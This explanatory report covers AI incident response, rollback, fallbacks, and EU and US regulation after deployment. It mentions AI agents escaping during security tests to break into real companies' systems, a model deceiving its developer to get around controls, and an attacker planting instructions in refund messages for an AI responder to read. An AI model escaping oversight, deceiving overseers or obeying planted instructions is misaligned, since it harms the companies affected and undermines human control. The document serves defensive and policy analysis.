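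Other frameworks followed, including two from 2025 by RAND and Apollo on loss of control over AI, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). But written frameworks don't show that companies can carry them out. Brennen says that few organisations are prepared for AI failures, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists response playbooks as something organisations could develop. FMF, an industry body of leading developers, warns governments in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) not to assume that a duty to report incidents will give anyone the ability to respond to them.

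The retailer may also lose its refund agent through no fault of its own if its supplier responds to an incident by withdrawing the model behind it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and their customers agree beforehand on a fallback, which is the simpler system, manual process or safe state that takes over.

### Working out a trigger

Suppose a day on the fallback costs the retailer $20,000, mostly in complaints and lost customers, and a day of uncontained fault costs $100,000. If p is the probability that there is a fault, the retailer should switch when

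p × $100,000 > $20,000, so p > 20%.

It should often switch to the fallback even when there is probably nothing wrong. If the fallback prevented only 80% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 25%.

An alarm doesn't come with a probability attached, but the retailer can estimate one from its records. Suppose a serious fault is present on 1% of days, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 2% of normal ones. When it sounds, the probability of a fault is

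(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%,

which is high enough to switch. If the alarm sounded on 5% of normal days, the probability would be only 15%. Somebody should then spend an hour looking at the payments before switching. An hour's delay costs about $640 on average at that probability, compared with about $830 for an hour on the fallback.

These figures leave out customers' losses, and the rate of serious faults is a guess if the retailer has had only two or three. The calculation is still useful because staff can debate its inputs before an incident, so that during one they only have to compare a number with a threshold.

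### Who may switch it off

In CoSAI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline and consults the lawyers, and an engineer carries it out. This process could take hours on a Saturday night. If there is a fault, each hour of waiting costs about $4,200, while each hour of a mistaken shutdown costs about $830, so the person on duty should be able to take the model offline alone.

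O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the Andon cord, which any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop the line. In one of their hypothetical cases, the executives are asleep early in the morning, so a team leader shuts down a model without their permission, as the playbook allows. The retailer could, however, require two people to agree to a restart, since waiting until Monday would do little harm.

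O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses where people would be too slow, but they also want staff to be able to act when no threshold has been crossed, since thresholds cover only the failures someone foresaw. Nelson and colleagues likewise suggest manual containment in addition to automated measures.

They also suggest considering how long each measure should last. An emergency workaround might have to end within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks. If a manager raised the agent's limit for Christmas and forgot to lower it, an expiry date would end the increase. It would also keep the retailer from leaving honest customers under an emergency restriction for a year.

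### Evidence, and what AI changes

Investigators of ordinary software can usually repeat a failure by giving the program the same input, but a language model's outputs can vary even when the input is the same. If the refund agent wrongly pays a certain claim in 10% of runs, a single rerun has a 90% chance of looking normal, and investigators need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the model's raw outputs along with the prompts and settings.

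Investigators also need records that traditional security logs lack. CoSAI's list includes the model's version, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls, its confidence and an identifier that links every step of a session. With these records, investigators of the refund system could tell whether the agent paid a claim because of a blank field, an outdated policy or a persuasive message. TechInformed reports that Microsoft published a playbook in June 2026 for reconstructing what happened inside its own AI services.

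Storing logs is rarely difficult. At 20 kilobytes per claim, the retailer would collect 200 megabytes a day. Protecting privacy is harder, because the logs contain customers' messages and photographs. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few records by default to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less to work from. If the retailer deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have nothing left to examine when the first fraud was confirmed on day 60. It could instead keep them for 90 days and let only investigators open them.

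Whether to contain the harm or copy the evidence first depends on the containment measure. Microsoft says to contain the harm before investigating, while CoSAI says to take forensic copies before containment. Withdrawing the agent's permission to pay destroys no evidence, so the retailer can do that immediately. Clearing the agent's memory, which CoSAI also lists as a containment measure, would erase the attacker's messages, so an engineer should copy them first.

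A failure often has no single cause. A supplier's update might make the agent slightly more likely to accept what it reads, a new rule might make the instruction to check evidence easier to miss, and a forum's message template might exploit both. Removing any one of the three might stop the wrong payments, and that one would then look like the only cause. Microsoft accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and advises against holding up the response until it does.

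### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores an earlier version of a model, prompt, data or configuration. It changes only what the system does afterwards. When OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, the rollback did not change the conversations users had already had with the flattering version.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which engineers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the outside world, which they can only partly reverse. The distinction follows the saga pattern, a 1987 idea from database research. A saga splits a long transaction into small steps, each with a compensating action that makes up for it if a later step fails.

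Compensating for an action may not undo its effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification, when the recipient has still read the notification. The paper classes completed financial settlements and deleted account archives as irreversible, and warns against software whose "undo" button hides this. The retailer can ask customers to return a wrong payment, but if each attempt costs $15 and 30% succeed, it recovers an average of only $12 per attempt on a $40 claim. It would also send demands to customers whose parcels really were lost.

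Restoring an old version of an agent can cause it to repeat payments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that if an agent orders a payment and receives no reply, it may pay twice by trying again, so it should first check the provider's records. The same can happen if an agent makes payments at one o'clock and engineers then restore its memory from noon, because the restored agent has no record of those payments. It may also regain a permission that staff withdrew after noon, which an attacker could exploit.

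The retailer can prevent double payments by giving each claim a unique number and programming the payment tool to reject any number it has already paid. Before a rollback, staff should suspend payments, compare the agent's records with the bank's, and identify which payments depended on the fault. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in such systems and finds that reversing effects outside the system is rarer still. Most of the surveyed systems can't list the decisions that relied on a bad record. If the retailer's log links each payment to its tracking data, a simple search will find every claim the agent paid based on a blank field.

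### When the fallback is overwhelmed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that it had introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars.

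The fallback worked until many cars needed it at once. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that it detected the first dark signals around noon, that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and that it suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

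SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because a suspension doesn't remove cars from the street. Dispatchers had already struggled to get help from the hotline during an emergency that June, when they had to make five calls totaling 38 minutes and still didn't get an effective response.

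Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Both changes are sensible, but an earthquake could produce other kinds of requests. At a March 2026 hearing, the company declined to say how many cars it has for each remote operator, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether the fallback could handle a surge in requests.

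The retailer can do this test on paper. Its staff can review 4,000 claims a day, so without the agent, 6,000 a day pile up. If the reviewers also continue the 100 random investigations, which take a quarter of their time, 7,000 a day pile up. Even at 6,000 a day, 30,000 customers are waiting after five days, and a new claim takes more than a week to be reviewed.

This also changes the trigger. If the cost of the fallback is proportional to the number of people waiting, it is $20,000 on the first day, $40,000 on the second and $100,000 on the fifth, which is as much as a fault that is certain to exist would cost. Switching therefore gives the retailer a few days to find out what is wrong.

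#### Rationing review

The retailer can avoid the queue by reviewing 4,000 claims a day and paying the rest under a fixed rule that doesn't involve the agent. The table compares ways to choose the 4,000, assuming that reviewers catch every fraudulent claim they review, that 2% of claims of every size are fraudulent, and that the 6,000 smallest claims average $20.

| Claims that staff review | What happens to the rest | Fraud paid per day | Main weakness |
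| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest first | They wait | None | The queue grows by 6,000 a day |
| Largest first | The retailer pays them | $2,400 | Fraudsters can make smaller claims |
| Highest fraud score first | The retailer pays them | About $930 | The classifier may be the part that has failed |
| A random 4,000 | The retailer pays them | $4,800 | Staff spend time on obviously honest claims |

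The $930 figure is based on the score bands from the earlier drift example. If fraudsters had learned to write claims that score low, the figure would be about $4,500. Reviewing the largest claims first is a reasonable compromise because it covers 70% of the money and doesn't depend on the classifier.

All the options that pay claims without review cost far less than the $20,000 queue, even with 6,000 claims paid unseen, because nearly all the customers are honest and the amounts are small. That would change if a fraud ring noticed the rule and submitted another 5,000 false claims a day. At $20 each, those would cost $100,000 a day.

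### People who have to take over

Reviewers who must take over from an AI system need the time, information and skill to do so. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after the airspeed readings failed, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that was still able to fly. All 228 people on board died. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the accident as an example of how complex automation can contribute to the worst failures. The accident shows that trained professionals can fail when they have to take over suddenly, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

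The retailer's reviewers face a slower version of this problem. If the agent handles all the routine claims for two years, the reviewers will see only unusual ones, and new staff may never learn the ordinary work. Reviewers may also come to rely on the agent's summaries. The figure of 4,000 claims a day could therefore be out of date by the time the retailer needs it.

The retailer could test how accurately its fifty reviewers work without the agent by having each of them judge six past claims with known answers once a year. If their error rate had risen from 4% to 10%, the difference across those 300 judgements would be about three times the usual random variation, so the test would probably reveal it. The retailer should also time the reviewers, because a drop from 80 claims a day each to 60 would reduce the fallback's capacity to 3,000 claims a day.

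Rehearsals test the rest of the plan. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and practical drills in which staff test containment and measure response times. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which, for example, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects faked videos. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies like Waymo to plan for their fleet's size and to test those plans with the city in discussion exercises and sometimes on the road. These recommendations come from people with relevant experience, not from measurements of whether rehearsal works.

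A retailer could collect its own evidence by running an unannounced drill on a Saturday, blanking the tracking fields in a test copy of the system and timing how long staff take to halt payments. If practice cut that time from six hours to one, each real fault would cost about $21,000 less. Even one drill could reveal that the manager on duty at weekends lacks permission to halt payments.

### Automated responders

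Since people respond slowly, another AI agent could respond first. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) combines language-model agents with an emulated copy of a computer network. In three attack scenarios on a 33-component test network, its recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading models. *AIR* (2026) instead builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent itself, and adds a new safeguard after each incident.

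More cautious designs leave the decision to a person. The method in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) generates a response plan of two or three pages for the specific incident, whereas ordinary playbooks often exceed 40 pages. Staff then check the plan instead of searching through a manual. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which acts by itself but records each step so that an "undo agent" can reverse a repair that makes things worse. The undo agent would help with a changed setting but not with a completed payment.

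Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that AI agents should handle most software alarms and call a person only when they are stuck. In response, Hochstein expects this to work in many cases but worries about the rare incident in which the agents don't call anyone, try several repairs and make each problem worse. The people who step in must then understand both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein gives no data for this prediction, but the 2026 security tests, in which AI agents entered real companies' systems, make it more plausible.

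The value of a responder depends heavily on whether it fails together with the system it protects. Suppose staff take six hours to stop a fault, at a cost of $25,000. A responder stops it within five minutes, at a cost of about $350, but when it fails, the confusion doubles the staff's time and the fault costs $50,000. If it fails in 10% of incidents, the average cost is

0.90 × $350 + 0.10 × $50,000 ≈ $5,300.

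If it fails in half of them, the average is about $25,200, and the retailer would be no better off than with no responder.

The refund agent and the responder may well fail together often. If they use the same supplier's model, one bad update could affect both. An attacker could also plant instructions in a refund message for the responder to read in the logs. CoSAI warns that AI tools for investigating incidents can themselves become targets, and suggests running them in isolation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that NIST's current guide, SP 800-61, doesn't presume that defenders use AI, so it offers little specific help here.

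The retailer can get most of the speed of an automated response while avoiding most of the risk. Ordinary software should stop the payments, for example by enforcing the $300,000 cap. An AI responder may also halt payments, collect evidence and suggest a repair, but only people should restart payments or change limits. They also need a single switch that disables the responder, so that its actions don't conflict with theirs.

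### Returning to service

The repaired agent has to pass a test before it handles money again. If the original fault appeared in 10% of runs, 30 clean reruns are weak evidence of an improvement, because the upper bound on the error rate is still about 10% by the rule of three. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean reruns. Because outputs vary, Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, with tests under varied conditions.

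CoSAI recommends returning the agent to service gradually, which is safer for payments but lets more claims build up. With reviewers handling 4,000 claims a day, 5,900 would go unanswered each day if the agent handled 1% of claims, 5,000 if it handled 10%, and 1,000 if it handled 50%. Two days at each stage would add about 23,800 claims to the 18,000 left waiting after a three-day halt, for a total of nearly 42,000.

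Clearing the backlog would also take four weeks, because the agent normally pays $240,000 a day and the $300,000 cap leaves room for only 1,500 extra claims of $40 each day. Managers would be tempted to raise the cap just after an incident, when they have least reason to trust the agent. Unless the incident was an attack, it would be better to pay small claims under the fixed rule from the start, so that no backlog builds up.

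### Two protocols for the refund system

Suppose furniture claims have tripled and investigators find more wrong decisions about them. The drift protocol might be:

1. Investigate 100 random furniture claims, and check the data feeds and the supplier's model.
2. If the chance of a serious rise in errors exceeds 20%, let the agent recommend but not pay furniture claims.
3. Review the largest claims first, and pay small ones under the fixed rule.
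4. Tell customers about the delay and the reason for it.
5. Repair the feed, or retrain the classifier on recent claims with confirmed answers.
6. Return in stages, and check the result again when the 60-day answers arrive.

Now suppose that hundreds of linked accounts are claiming $199 each. The exploitation protocol might be:

1. Stop automatic payments to the linked accounts at once, and to all new accounts if the links are unclear.
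2. Copy the logs, messages and settings, restrict access to the copies, and keep the suspect claims out of the training data.
3. Check the payment limits, and replace passwords from a device that the attackers can't have reached.
4. Search older claims and other parts of the system for the same pattern.
5. Inform the lawyers, who know the legal reporting deadlines, and tell customers about delays without revealing which check found the fraud.
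6. Attack the repaired system with the original method and with variations before payments resume.

Nelson and colleagues warn that if staff look only at the known targets, the incident may continue elsewhere unnoticed, which is why step 4 includes a search. They also describe a choice that exists only when there is an attacker. The retailer could let some claims through to learn who is behind them, but the thieves may use the time to find a larger weakness, and the retailer should get the legal department's agreement first.

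The protocols for drift and for attack conflict in several places. Recent claims are the best training data after drift but the worst after an attack. Publishing a rule that small claims will be paid helps honest customers, but a fraud ring can use it to decide what to submit next. Investigating 100 claims before acting is reasonable while errors accumulate slowly, but a ring that has found a weakness can multiply its claims overnight.

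When staff can't tell which case they face, they should start with the payment hold, the copies and the ban on training, even though some honest customers will have to wait a few days. They can relax these measures once the investigation points to drift.

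## What do laws and regulators require after deployment?

An organisation that has contained an incident may also have to report it, sometimes within a day or two. The EU's AI Act covers many industries. The US has no federal equivalent, but bank regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several states regulate some AI systems. The table compares the main rules.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they must monitor | What they must report, and how fast | What happens if they fail |
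| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Mainly suppliers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | Performance and risks throughout the system's life | Serious incidents, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Forced correction or withdrawal, and for most breaches fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, the largest general-purpose models | Their developers | Risks on the scale of the whole EU | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Fines up to the same limits |
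| US guidance on bank models | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Whether models still perform as expected | Nothing, though a separate rule covers serious security incidents, within 36 hours | No penalty for ignoring the guidance itself |
| US medical-device law | Device makers | Complaints, and whatever else the FDA sets for the device | Deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Recalls and court action |
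| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Catastrophic risks | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation |

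None of these rows applies to the refund system. The retailer is not a bank, it rents its language model instead of developing one, and the EU does not list refunds as a high-risk use. If the retailer has customers in the EU, its agent must tell them that they are dealing with an AI. EU lawmakers did not postpone this duty when they delayed others in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU's data-protection law also gives the retailer 72 hours to tell a regulator about a leak of personal data that could harm people, which might include the agent sending one customer's bank details to another. No AI law would require the retailer to report the loss of $300,000 to fraudsters overnight.

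### High-risk systems in the EU

If the retailer started letting customers pay in instalments and built a model to judge their credit, it would have far more to do under the AI Act, which lists credit scoring as high-risk.

Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues for the system's whole life. The retailer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add any risks its monitoring reveals. It must also adopt safeguards until it can judge the residual risk acceptable. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not the retailer's own losses from bad loans.

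Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. It does not specify a statistical test, a sample size or a frequency. One retailer could calculate a population stability index once a month while another investigated 100 random cases a day, and both could claim to comply. Only the second would be likely to notice concept drift.

Under Article 73, the supplier must report a serious incident to the national authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Indirect harm also counts. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to harm a patient. The supplier usually has 15 days to report, but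 only 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. It may send an incomplete report first.

These deadlines run from the day the supplier becomes aware of the incident. If the credit model wrongly rejected applicants from one ethnic group for a year before anybody compared rejection rates across groups, the retailer could still report on time. The deadlines therefore matter less than Article 72, which is meant to make the retailer look for such problems.

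Article 73 also requires the supplier to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. An engineer who rolls back a faulty model within the hour, as a good incident plan might require, should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities quickly.

A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties six days before they were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the retailer's credit model, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards. A company that follows the published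 standards will be presumed to comply with the matching duties, so the standards may eventually determine how much monitoring is enough.

Articles 72 and 73 are probably delayed in practice too, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that define such systems are among those delayed. The new dates do not cover the two articles directly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 9 is in those sections, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter.

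### General-purpose models and the escaped agents

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the retailer rents. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks. The developer must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines, such as five days to report a serious security breach like the theft of a model's weights.

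These rules may face their first big test over the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real companies' systems during security tests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the breaches and whether any EU organisations were affected. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

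*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and Anthropic did not think it was running one.

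People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A company could answer that the article applies only to models on the market, and that the tests involved models that were not.

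Both readings create problems. If the exemption applies, the law does not cover a developer's most capable models while they run without the safeguards that released versions have. If it does not apply, companies risk fines for accidents during tests that the law is meant to encourage. Timing may also matter, because the Commission could only enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened before then.

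### Models in US banks

US banks have managed "model risk" under official guidance since 2011. Model risk is the chance that decisions based on a model's output will have bad financial consequences, including when someone misuses a model that works correctly. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

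The guidance bases the amount of checking a model needs on its materiality, which depends on exposure (how much of the business relies on the model) and purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages is material because of its exposure. A model that calculates a legally required figure may be material because of its purpose, even if the sums are small. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than keep it on a list and watch for signs that it has become material.

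Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the number by about 14, so an excess of 60 would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the same excess is weaker evidence. The bank sets its own limits for how large a deviation is acceptable, and may adjust or rebuild the model if the results stay outside them.

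Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. The Federal Reserve applies both practices to models that banks buy, even though the vendor may keep the code and training data secret.

The guidance is not binding. It says a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law.

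SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. If a large bank ran the refund system, the guidance would cover the fraud classifier but not the agent that pays refunds. The regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of such AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026.

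In November the OCC, acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". An agent's risk under the framework depends on what could happen if it fails and how much it can do without a person, not on how advanced it is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

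The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the person watching must have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. For example, a manager who can't halt payments at weekends would not qualify. For riskier uses, the framework suggests that banks test how they would suspend an agent and continue without it. But it creates no new requirements, so it does not oblige banks to run these tests.

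Bank examiners can still question banks about their AI systems. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of AI questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

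Some politicians want binding rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank.

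The one firm deadline for banks requires them to tell their regulator about a serious security breach within 36 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this rule with the regulators' unenforceable promise to tell banks about breaches on their own side within 72 hours.

### Medical devices that change

A company that sells an AI medical device in the US normally needs the FDA's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for a model that needs regular retraining. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve certain updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

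Under the FDA's guidance, these plans should include a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The device must keep its original intended use, so a company can't use a plan to turn a sepsis model into one that predicts heart attacks.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis model plans to retrain it every year under a protocol that allows the release of a new version only if the company is 95% confident that it catches at least 80% of cases. If the new version catches 84 of 100 test cases, the company can't release it, because the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 77%. If it catches 336 of 400, also 84%, the lower bound is about 81% and the company can release it. The protocol is useful because the company has to choose the limit and the calculation before it sees the result.

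A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. It does not cover cases where the model stays the same but the hospital's patients change, as happened when COVID-19 arrived. The FDA can require monitoring for a particular device, and in a January 2025 draft it encouraged companies to describe how they would monitor performance in use. In September 2025 it was still asking the public how best to measure that performance.

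Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions, usually within 30 days, or within 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. This requirement works poorly when a sepsis model misses a case, because staff may never notice the error. Some AI tools also fall outside the reporting system, such as Epic's original sepsis model, which the FDA had never cleared.

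### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

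California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 injured nobody and were taking part in evaluations, so the law probably didn't require anyone to report the break-ins to the state.

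New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a similar revenue threshold but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in a state law.

The fines are small for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Bad publicity may be a larger threat to such a company than the fines.

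### Voluntary standards

An organisation that no AI law covers can still follow a voluntary standard. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends plans for monitoring after deployment, handling user appeals, responding to incidents and switching the system off. There is no certificate for following the framework, and nobody checks whether organisations do.

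ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The auditors examine the management process, such as whether somebody is responsible for each risk and whether the organisation reviews its own work. They do not certify that a particular model is accurate or safe. The retailer could hold a valid certificate on the weekend when its agent pays every claim with a blank tracking field. But an auditor might have exposed the problem beforehand by asking who can halt payments on a Saturday.

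### Paperwork or safety?

Critics object that such duties mainly produce documents. A regulator can check whether a monitoring plan exists much more easily than whether it would catch a failure, so companies put their effort into writing the plan. The retailer could write a 60-page plan, calculate a drift index every month and file the results without anyone reading them.

The history of US bank guidance gives this argument some support. According to Davis Polk, the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that it did not require small banks to validate every model each year. A Wolters Kluwer study found that after 15 years of such guidance, 72% of banks still lacked an AI "kill switch" and a way to report failures (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). Wolters Kluwer sells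 compliance products to banks, so it benefits from alarming figures. The guidance also never specifically required a kill switch, so the result may show that banks did little more than regulators asked.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have a similar weakness, because a supplier can conclude that its system falls under an exception, although it must document and register that conclusion.

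Defenders of these laws can reply that documents make it possible to hold somebody responsible. Without a duty to report, US authorities could not have penalised Cruise for false and incomplete reports about its collision. Disclosure also helps other companies. For example, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. A reporting duty would make such warnings depend less on goodwill, provided that regulators pass them on.

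The reply is stronger for reporting than for planning, because a regulator can check the facts in an incident report against logs, victims' accounts and other companies' reports, but a plan only promises future action. Regulators could make plans easier to check by asking for results, such as how long staff took to halt the system in the last unannounced drill. There is still no good evidence on whether AI laws reduce harm, since the EU's high-risk duties have not begun and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.
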